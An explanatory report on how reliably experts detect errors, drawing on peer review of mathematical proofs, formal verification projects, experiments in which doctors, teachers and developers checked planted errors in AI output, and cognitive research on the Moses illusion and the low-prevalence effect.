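Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. The seminar participants had plenty of expertise and time, but they were reading to learn and use the method, and they had good reason to assume that someone else had verified it.

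The same thing happened in economics. In early 2026, software from the company Axiom Math flagged a gap in Robert Aumann's proof of a famous 1976 theorem. The proof relied on an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called colleagues about the gap. At first they thought that the assumption made sense and that Aumann must have known it was true.

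### From published errors to a detection rate

Lamport's count covers only papers that passed review, so it does not show that referees miss a third of errors.

Suppose a share *f* of submitted papers contain a serious error, and referees catch a share *d* of those papers. If authors fix every error that referees catch, a share *f*(1 − *d*) of published papers contain a serious error. By Lamport's count, this share is one third. If half of all submissions had a serious error, then 1 − *d* is two thirds, so referees caught a third of the flawed papers. If 40% of submissions had one, then 1 − *d* is five sixths, so referees caught only a sixth.

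Some authors can't repair the error, so the journal rejects the paper. If no paper with a caught error were ever published, the share of published papers with an error would be *f*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *fd*), because the total number of published papers would shrink too. The same count would then imply a higher detection rate.

| Submissions with a serious error | Detection rate if authors repair caught errors | Detection rate if caught papers disappear |
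|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% | 67% |
| 80% | 58% | 88% |

We therefore can't tell from the published record whether referees catch most flawed papers or almost none. To find out, we would need to know how many submissions contain errors before refereeing, and no one seems to have measured this.

Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that referees rarely find serious mistakes, which would make *fd*, the share of submissions in which they catch one, small. If it is 5% and authors repair what the referees find, the share of flawed submissions is a third plus 5%, or about 38%, and the detection rate is about 13%. If it is 10%, the detection rate is 23%. Both rates are below the 25% to 34% that medical reviewers achieved on planted errors.

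This is a rough estimate based on one reader's reviews and on impressions from interviews. It may be too pessimistic, because a referee's question about a gap may lead the author to find and fix a serious error that nobody records as a catch. Still, Lamport's count is hard to reconcile with a high detection rate unless serious errors are very common in submissions and referees find them much more often than the interviewees recalled.

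### Mathematicians judging short proofs

Experimenters can avoid the problem of the unknown *f* by giving many mathematicians the same argument. They have mostly used short proofs at undergraduate level, so length and unfamiliar material can't explain a missed error.

In *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge whether purported proofs were valid. Instead of deriving a step, they sometimes tried it on an example and accepted it if the example worked. They also read a proof differently depending on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written it, much as referees do with authors they trust.

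Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates for *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often than the students did, which suggests they were working out why one line followed from another. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. But the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

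Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), which asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from calculus. The usual formula for the integral of a power of *x* doesn't work for 1/*x*, so the argument took the limit of the formula as the power approached −1. It didn't justify why the limit of the integrals should equal the integral of the limit. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether the proof was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

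The researchers then told those who had accepted the argument why others had rejected it, and most did not change their minds. They had probably noticed the missing step but thought it didn't need a justification. This makes it hard to calculate a detection rate even for a proof of a few lines, because many competent readers may not consider a deliberately omitted justification an error. A false statement with a counterexample is a much cleaner test, since readers can't reasonably disagree about it once they have seen the counterexample.

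### What complete checks have found

A *formal proof* is a proof written so that a computer program can check every step. Writing one forces someone, or some AI system, to fill in all the steps that the published version skipped, and any errors in them then come to light. (It can replace human checking of the steps, although, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains, someone must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.)

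The largest such project covers the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 1983 mathematicians announced that the proof was complete, but the magazine Plus reports that fixing a problem in it took nine years and another paper of over 1,000 pages.

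In October 2026, Axiom Math published a formal version of the whole proof. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, had written it in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the errors it exposed were minor: typos, wrong table entries, and conditions an author had forgotten to state. But 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

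The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results used to show that the list is complete. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof depends on a false assertion. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), identifies a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49). This group has 58,800 elements, far fewer than many of the groups in the classification, and any specialist would have known it. Yet for 40 years, nobody seems to have published that it invalidated the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how they proved the theorem by a different route.

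Even if each of the 34 departures came from a different article, they would affect only about 7% of the articles, far below the third in Lamport's count. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Lamport might have counted some of the forgotten conditions as serious errors. Group theorists had also been using and repairing the classification for decades before the computer check, whereas Bergman reviewed papers soon after publication, when few others had tried to use them. Still, the comparison suggests that a third is too high for heavily used mathematics.

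A smaller project found the same pattern. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a formal check of a theorem behind a major result in quantum computing. The published version required one parameter, *k*, to be at least *md*, the product of two other parameters, but a later step in the proof needed *k* to be at least 400*md*. The mistake was typographical, and the theorem's conclusion held once the researchers corrected the condition. A referee would have noticed it only by checking the printed condition against the step that used it.

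People now also check proofs written by AI systems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, and it withdrew three within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Three out of 722 is not an error rate, because nobody could have checked the rest in one day.

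Reviewers had spent longer on an earlier set of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. One reviewer thought a condition in a proof about quantum games was the wrong way round. The formula in the manuscript had a bar over a symbol, which made it refer to the probability of losing a round. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of winning. The objection was mathematically reasonable for the altered formula, but the proof did not contain the error. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) records that the reviewer's side withdrew the objection.

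Across 18 assessments of the ten results, Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed serious error in any main result. The assessments varied in depth, and one reviewer asked for a major revision because some passages were too compressed to verify. We can learn little from this episode about how many errors reviewers catch, because there may have been none to catch. But it is a good example of a false alarm in material where serious errors may be very rare.

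### Why most results survive

Mathematicians can reasonably reply that errors in proofs matter less than the counts suggest, because the theorems usually turn out to be true. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, collects many examples. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers it reviewed were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were plainly wrong. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. She spent three years on the work and repaired all but one paper without major changes to the theorems.

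Lamport's count supports this too, since in most of the papers with a serious error, Bergman had not shown any result to be false. One likely explanation is that mathematicians seldom try to prove a statement unless they already have good reasons to believe it, such as examples, analogies with known theorems and partial results, and those reasons remain even if the proof is wrong.

Another part of the reply is that the community will find the errors that do matter. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that people usually discover mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and that the author is most often the one who discovers them. While correcting the final proofs of a paper for *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, one author found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The author withdrew the paper, and someone else proved the result two years later.

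This is a good defence of mathematics, but it doesn't help the case for referees. In these examples, the result survived because it was true or because someone found the error after expert review had missed it. Errors found in use are found too late for someone who has to approve the work before anyone uses it. And errors in papers that nobody uses may never be found.

Some important results also have to be withdrawn. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists a theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1999 that its author, Semyon Alesker, retracted in 2007 with the words "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Two theorems from *Inventiones Mathematicae* had similar outcomes. Errors can go unnoticed for years even in widely used theorems. Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in 1961 that many people knew and used before Amnon Neeman described a counterexample in 2002.

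Bernstein's list also includes a 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that became an international standard. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof. This error could not be fixed without changing the result, and they presented practical attacks on the encryption.

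## Do professionals catch errors planted in AI output?

Journal reviewers read a text in order to judge it, but professionals who check AI output are usually trying to finish another task. A doctor opens an AI-drafted reply to answer a patient, and a teacher looks at a suggested mark to grade a student. In three experiments published since 2025, researchers gave doctors and teachers wrong AI output, or wrong output labeled as AI, and recorded what they did with it.

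### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Patients in the United States often write to their doctors through an online portal, and AI systems now draft some of the replies for the doctor to edit and send. More than 100 health systems already use AI this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues simulated this process in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to each of 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Four of the drafts contained an error.

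One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the paper for clinicians, gives the average miss rate as 66.6%, so the physicians caught about a third of the errors. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and that may have been luck. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four would be 22%.

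Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the message but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits would therefore overestimate how well its doctors were checking the drafts.

The range from 13 to 15 is narrow for errors that differ so much. A misspelled drug name is visible on the page, whereas the reply about the child could consist entirely of true sentences. To catch that omission, a physician had to read the patient's message, think about what might be wrong with the child, and notice that the draft didn't mention it. Fifteen of the 20 missed the omission. Primary care physicians know what ketoacidosis is and how to spell, so lack of knowledge probably explains few of the misses. It seems more likely that many skimmed drafts that looked fine.

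After the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Yet 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one message with an error, so at least 17 must have sent an error and still agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

This is more reasonable than it sounds, because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, and a physician who misses an error has no reason to trust the AI less. But reviewers' trust is therefore poor evidence of a system's reliability. People judge reliability by the errors they notice, so those who miss the most errors will tend to trust the system most.

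Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error. If so, doctors could do worse in ordinary work, where serious errors are presumably rarer than four in 18 drafts. But the physicians may also have taken less care than usual because a careless answer in a simulation would not harm a real patient. With only 20 physicians and four errors, the detection rate has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points either way.

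### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They wanted to measure *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Unlike Biro's physicians, who had to do something with every draft, the physicians in this trial were free to ignore the AI altogether.

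All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical sources. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, the errors were supposed to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor.

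Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in marked the answers. The marking scheme, which appears in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for:

- each plausible diagnosis, up to three
- the findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis
- the diagnosis the physician finally chose
- up to three sensible next steps.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Simple gap | Adjusted gap |
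|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for the chosen diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The simple gap is the difference between the two means. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can easily end up with somewhat better diagnosticians. Here the adjustment widened the gap, so the most likely explanation is that the physicians given the flawed advice were slightly better diagnosticians to begin with. The 95% confidence interval for the 14.0-point gap runs from 8.3 to 19.7, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result.

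Both versions of the gap understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered the scores of physicians who read it, because they average over all six cases and the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest could hardly have been misled by it, so the loss among those who did consult it would be about 40 points per flawed case.

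However, the comparison group received correct recommendations for every case, which probably raised its score. Physicians with no AI might have scored well below 84.9%, but the trial didn't include any. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from flawed advice.

In a follow-up by the same group, all 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated the ratings from the answers of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. They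 were evidently able to do better with the same flawed advice once they had a hint about which parts to doubt. (Some may have simply followed the traffic light, in which case they had swapped one machine's opinion for another's.)

Specialists also follow wrong suggestions about images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

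### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Wrong advice from a human colleague might mislead physicians just as much. Neither the Pakistani trial nor Biro's experiment tested this. All the advice in the trial came from ChatGPT, and the physicians in Biro's experiment never edited drafts that they thought a nurse or another doctor had written.

The best way to reduce these errors depends on why people accept bad advice. If they defer to AI in particular, warnings about AI might help. If they defer to any confident suggestion that arrives before they have formed their own view, it may be better to have them commit to an answer first. The physicians in the trial had all taken a course on judging AI output, and those given flawed advice still did much worse than the others.

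Separating the two explanations requires showing people the same error and changing only who supposedly made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work in a subject they taught, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader.

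The mark was always 5, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had got four of five parts right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version, only one part was right and the student deserved 2. A list next to the work showed which parts were right, so working out the fair mark took no expertise. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far this was from the fair mark, in either direction, so a teacher who kept the 5 was three points off.

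| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it stayed further from the fair mark than the other teachers did. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 points, which they report as their headline figure of 22%. When the mark was too lenient, teachers who thought an AI had given it stayed slightly closer to the fair mark, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

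A mistake attributed to a colleague did nearly as much harm as one attributed to an AI. When a harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers were still 1.39 points off on average. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to that error, and only for students who had been marked down.

Teachers removed roughly half of the three-point error when the mark was too harsh, but less than 40% when it was too lenient. Some of this difference may be deliberate kindness. Several teachers commented that they take account of illness, learning difficulties or a student's circumstances at home, so they may have noticed that a mark was too high and chosen to leave part of the error in.

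The teachers who deferred most to the harsh AI mark were not the ones an administrator would worry about. The AI label had a clear effect on:

- teachers under 51 (0.46 points)
- teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44)
- teachers who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49)
- humanities teachers (0.53).

The effect was too small to distinguish from zero among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, were less confident with technology, or taught science or mathematics. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups are uncertain because the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Still, these results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are better at overseeing it.

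The effect of the label is much better established than the reason for it. The researchers' explanation is that a harsh AI grader seems competent, so teachers let its mark stand. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect. But the same paper reports that teachers credited human graders with more ability than AI graders in both the harsh and lenient versions, which makes this explanation odd. The teachers also answered the questions about ability after entering their mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

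The teachers did not think highly of AI grading in general either. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Yet these Greek teachers gave the AI's harsh marks more weight than a colleague's. Biro's physicians, who missed the AI's errors, had trusted it. Asking people whether they trust a system therefore seems to be a poor way to predict whether they will correct it.

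### Which experiment gives a detection rate?

| Experiment | What the professional did | What the researchers measured | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Edited and sent a drafted reply | Whether the error was still in the reply | About 33% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosed a case, with optional advice | Quality of the whole diagnosis | Can't be calculated |
| Goulas and colleagues | Replaced a suggested mark | Distance from the fair mark | Can't be calculated |

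Only Biro's experiment gives a true detection rate. The researchers knew what was wrong with each faulty draft, every physician could correct it, and the reply each physician sent shows whether they did.

In Qazi's trial, a physician who read the wrong advice and spotted the error would get the same score as one who never opened ChatGPT. A physician could also spot the error and still lose points for vague next steps. The 14-point gap measures the damage to the final product, which is arguably what a hospital should care about most, but it can't show what share of the errors physicians caught.

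The teachers' average doesn't show how many of them acted on the error. The average distance would be 1.5 points if half of them had corrected a harsh mark fully and the other half had left it alone, but also if every teacher had moved it halfway, from 5 to 6.5. In the first case half of the teachers failed to act on the error, while in the second all of them noticed that something was wrong but none fixed it completely. Goulas and colleagues say they made the right mark easy to infer to isolate teachers' reluctance to override an AI. Teachers who left the mark at 5 may therefore have seen the error, which undercuts the further claim that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones.

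Biro's 33% is close to the 25% to 34% of planted errors that journal reviewers caught, but it is in one way stronger evidence that reviewers miss errors, because errors that people noticed but didn't report are unlikely to explain it. A journal reviewer may notice an error and not report it, especially after finding enough to reject the paper. A physician who notices that a draft overlooks a blood clot has a strong reason to fix it, and still has that reason with the next draft.

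The similarity between the rates could easily be a coincidence, since the tasks have little in common. A journal reviewer may spend hours on a long paper with many faults, while the physicians in Biro's study read short messages with at most one planted error each. One might have expected errors in the short messages to be much easier to catch.

False alarms mainly waste time for physicians who edit drafts. A physician who discarded every draft and wrote all 18 replies personally would have removed all four of the AI's errors but gained nothing from the AI.

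### Code and court filings

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code, some of it labeled as written by a language model and some unlabeled. The label led participants to take longer but not to examine the code more thoroughly. This is mildly encouraging, because they didn't accept the labeled code without checking it. But eye movements show only where someone looked and for how long, and a reviewer can look at a bug for a long time without noticing it.

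*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code that researchers had planted faults in. Some worked unaided, and others started from a ChatGPT review that they could change or discard. Those given the review kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had flagged. They found no more of the serious faults than the developers who worked unaided.

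The 89% may not reflect deference, since a developer should keep a comment that is right. The narrowing of attention is more worrying, because a developer who reads only where the AI has commented can still reject its bad comments but is unlikely to notice what it missed. Similarly, the physicians could check everything in Biro's drafts without finding what had been left out. ChatGPT is far better at reviewing code now than it was in 2024, which makes its comments more useful but probably also makes people less inclined to look elsewhere in the code.

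In law, the evidence comes from real cases in which lawyers submitted documents citing court decisions that AI systems had invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year despite penalties from judges. A fabricated citation looks just like a real one, but anyone who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist. Apparently, nobody did this before any of these documents were filed.

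We can't calculate a detection rate from these filings because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers caught and removed before filing. The count also includes non-lawyers who represented themselves. It does show that the threat of a public penalty hasn't made everyone do a simple check.

Liu and colleagues also planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but they gave these to AI models instead of lawyers. GPT-5, run as an agent that could take several steps to check each excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate and precision, was only 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so nearly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. A lawyer would have to check every flag to find out which.

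## What makes an error more or less likely to be caught?

Journal reviewers and the doctors who edited AI drafts both caught around a third of the planted errors, but some errors were much easier to catch than others. BMJ reviewers caught biased randomisation far more often than errors about the study's context.

Whether a reviewer catches an error may depend on the kind of error, how the reviewer reads, how common errors are, and who the reviewer is. Researchers have tested some of these factors in experiments, but for others we have only correlations. For example, Cole's readers who spent longer on the stem-cell article found slightly more discrepancies, but that could be because extra time helps or because careful people take longer.

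### Three kinds of error and three ways of checking

Some errors contradict something else on the page, like the wrong subtraction in the stem-cell article, which anyone who can subtract could have found. But a text with 100 statements contains 4,950 pairs, and nobody checks them all, so the reviewer has to guess which ones might conflict.

Other errors contradict only what the reader knows from outside the text. One of the AI drafts in Biro's experiment gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and the rest of the draft could have been consistent with it. To catch an error like this, a physician has to remember the current guidance while reading the draft. A physician who doesn't know it can look it up, but has no reason to unless something seems wrong.

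Omissions are hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page to compare or look up. The reviewer has to work out what a good text would contain and then notice what is missing. The physicians who read the draft about the child with signs of ketoacidosis had to think of the diagnosis themselves. Omissions are also hard for AI reviewers, and were the only errors that every system in Litvak's test missed.

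A checklist should help reviewers catch omissions, because it lists what ought to be there. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* in which reviewers used a checklist of what a research report should include. The final manuscripts scored 0.19 standard deviations higher for quality, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.61, so checklists might help a fair amount or not at all. Manuscript quality also doesn't show how many omissions the reviewers noticed.

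It isn't clear which of the three kinds of error is hardest to catch, because no experiment seems to have planted equal numbers of each and compared the results. Biro's comes closest, with a misspelled drug name, outdated guidance and two failures to respond to urgent symptoms. The physicians missed all four about equally often, but with only four errors and 20 people, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Cole's readers missed nearly all the contradictions in their article, which suggests that errors can be hard to catch even when all the evidence is on the page.

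### The Moses illusion

Even a reader who knows the relevant fact may not use it. When people are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. An article in The Conversation by a psychologist who studies the illusion reports that 80% of their participants failed to notice the wrong name. The researchers had warned them that some questions would contain a mistake and had shown them an example.

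The question about Moses was unusually effective. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that people in the 1981 study fell for 52.3% of such questions on average. The rate dropped to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name. The illusion disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon.

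Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether ignorance could explain the illusion. They gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them containing a wrong detail and each with the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Afterwards they checked whether each person knew the facts. People answered 54% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, and excluding the questions where a person didn't know the fact only lowered this to 52%.

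Lack of motivation explains little of it either. In another of their experiments, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. These students answered an average of 8.05 of the 20 faulty questions as if they were sound, compared with 9.58 for students whose pay didn't depend on their answers. The number of correct answers did not rise significantly.

People who miss an error don't seem to have skipped the wrong word. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) describe an experiment that timed reading word by word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. So a record of where reviewers looked, such as the eye-tracking data from the code-review experiment, can't show that they checked what they read.

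The leading explanation is that people compare a sentence only roughly with what they remember, and look closely only if the match is poor. Moses is a good match for Noah because he is also an Old Testament figure who received commands from God involving water. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) likewise found that how well people did tended to depend on how close the wrong word was in meaning to the right one. This would make errors in fluent output harder for reviewers to catch, because a wrong detail there usually fits the sentence and is the same kind of thing as the correct one.

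Beucler and colleagues also found that people who missed an error in a question were less confident in their answer than when the question had no error. This happened even when they had to answer quickly while doing a second task. A reviewer might likewise feel slightly uneasy about a faulty passage without knowing why. Asking reviewers to mark such passages may be worthwhile, but an experiment on trivia questions can't show that this would work for a research paper.

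### Does expertise protect against it?

Experts have seen the facts of their subject many times, so a wrong one should stand out. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested this by having graduate students in biology and history answer questions from both subjects while watching for errors. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (The forty-niners went to California for gold.) According to The Conversation, the biology students also tried to answer "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?"

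The students were less likely to fall for errors in their own subject. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of graduate study, but the biologists being more careful in general wouldn't explain this result, because the historians did better on the history questions.

Expertise did not remove the illusion, however, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the errors. The students must have seen the highlighted words, but they still sometimes failed to notice that the words contradicted what they knew. Journal reviewers may therefore miss some errors about things they know well.

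Findings from trivia questions may not carry over to reviewers, because a trivia question directs attention to the answer and away from the premise. Reviewers aren't answering a question, and they can reread a passage as often as they like. In an experiment closer to reviewing, described in The Conversation, people read stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, though they should have known enough to catch at least 70%. So even when checking was their only task, they missed more than half of the errors they could have caught.

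These readers weren't experts and the stories were fiction, so it is probably a coincidence that their 30% is close to the rates for journal reviewers. The gap between 30% and 70% is more informative because it separates the errors people failed to notice from those they lacked the knowledge to recognise. The medical experiments couldn't separate the two. Schroter's team, for instance, knew which errors each reviewer had reported, but not which others the reviewer would have recognised if someone had pointed them out.

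Giving readers more time or highlighting a passage doesn't reliably help them catch errors. In one experiment, the same group of psychologists played the stories aloud more slowly. In another, they printed the critical information in red and told people to pay particular attention to it. Both changes made people more likely to repeat the false information in a later test. The test measured what people had learned from the stories, so it is only indirect evidence about what they noticed while reading. Asking people to edit the story and mark its mistakes made them less likely to repeat the errors.

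### Ease of reading and belief

If people look closely only when something seems unfamiliar, text that is easy to read might get less scrutiny. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested this by changing the font. They gave 32 undergraduates the Moses question and a question with no error, which asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. About half read the questions in a clear black font and the rest in a grey script. They repeated the experiment with 60 other students and a question about Joshua, instead of Jonah, being swallowed by a whale.

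| Answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| "Two" to the Moses question (wrong) | 88% | 53% |
| "Switzerland" to the sound question (right) | 88% | 53% |
| "Whale" or "fish" to the Joshua question (wrong) | 47% | 23% |
| "Switzerland" in the repeat (right) | 63% | 50% |

The hard font made students less likely to give the first answer that came to mind, whether it was right or wrong. In the first experiment, this did exactly as much harm as good. The font seems to have made students more doubtful in general, without making them much better at telling sound questions from faulty ones. A reviewer who became similarly doubtful might catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

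Song and Schwarz also review evidence that ease of reading affects belief directly. People were more likely to accept a statement such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colour of the print made it easy to read, and more likely to believe a claim when it rhymed. The usual explanation is that easy text feels familiar, and people treat familiarity as a sign of truth.

It is uncertain whether this applies to experts. Cantor and Marsh's results make it plausible that experts rely on some of the same shortcuts, but the font experiments used small groups of undergraduates and only a few questions. Experts reading about their own subject can draw on much more than how easy the text feels. Clear writing also differs from a clear font. Well-organised prose could make a false statement feel familiar, but it could also make a missing step easier to see, and the referees who complain about compressed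 proofs would presumably prefer it. These experiments therefore don't justify making AI models write badly.

There is better evidence that experts' scrutiny depends on what they think of the conclusion or its source. The orthopaedic reviewers reported half as many errors when a paper had a positive result, mathematicians say they check trusted authors' work less strictly, and the Greek teachers deferred a little more to a harsh mark when it was labelled as AI.

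### What happens when errors are rare

In a visual search experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each one contains a particular target. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how many of the images had a target. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images had one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. (Prevalence here is the same thing as the base rate.)

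Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Some of the difference may be because the radiologists concentrated harder in the unusual setting of the session.

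A rare type of target can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the more common items but only 27% of the rarest. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that about one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Similarly, a reviewer may often find mistakes in papers but rarely see a sign error that invalidates a proof.

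Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They separated two things:

- *Sensitivity* is how well people can tell an image with a target from one without.
- The *criterion* is how much evidence people want before they say that a target is there.

When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The pooled effect on the evidence they required was 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably too high because small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

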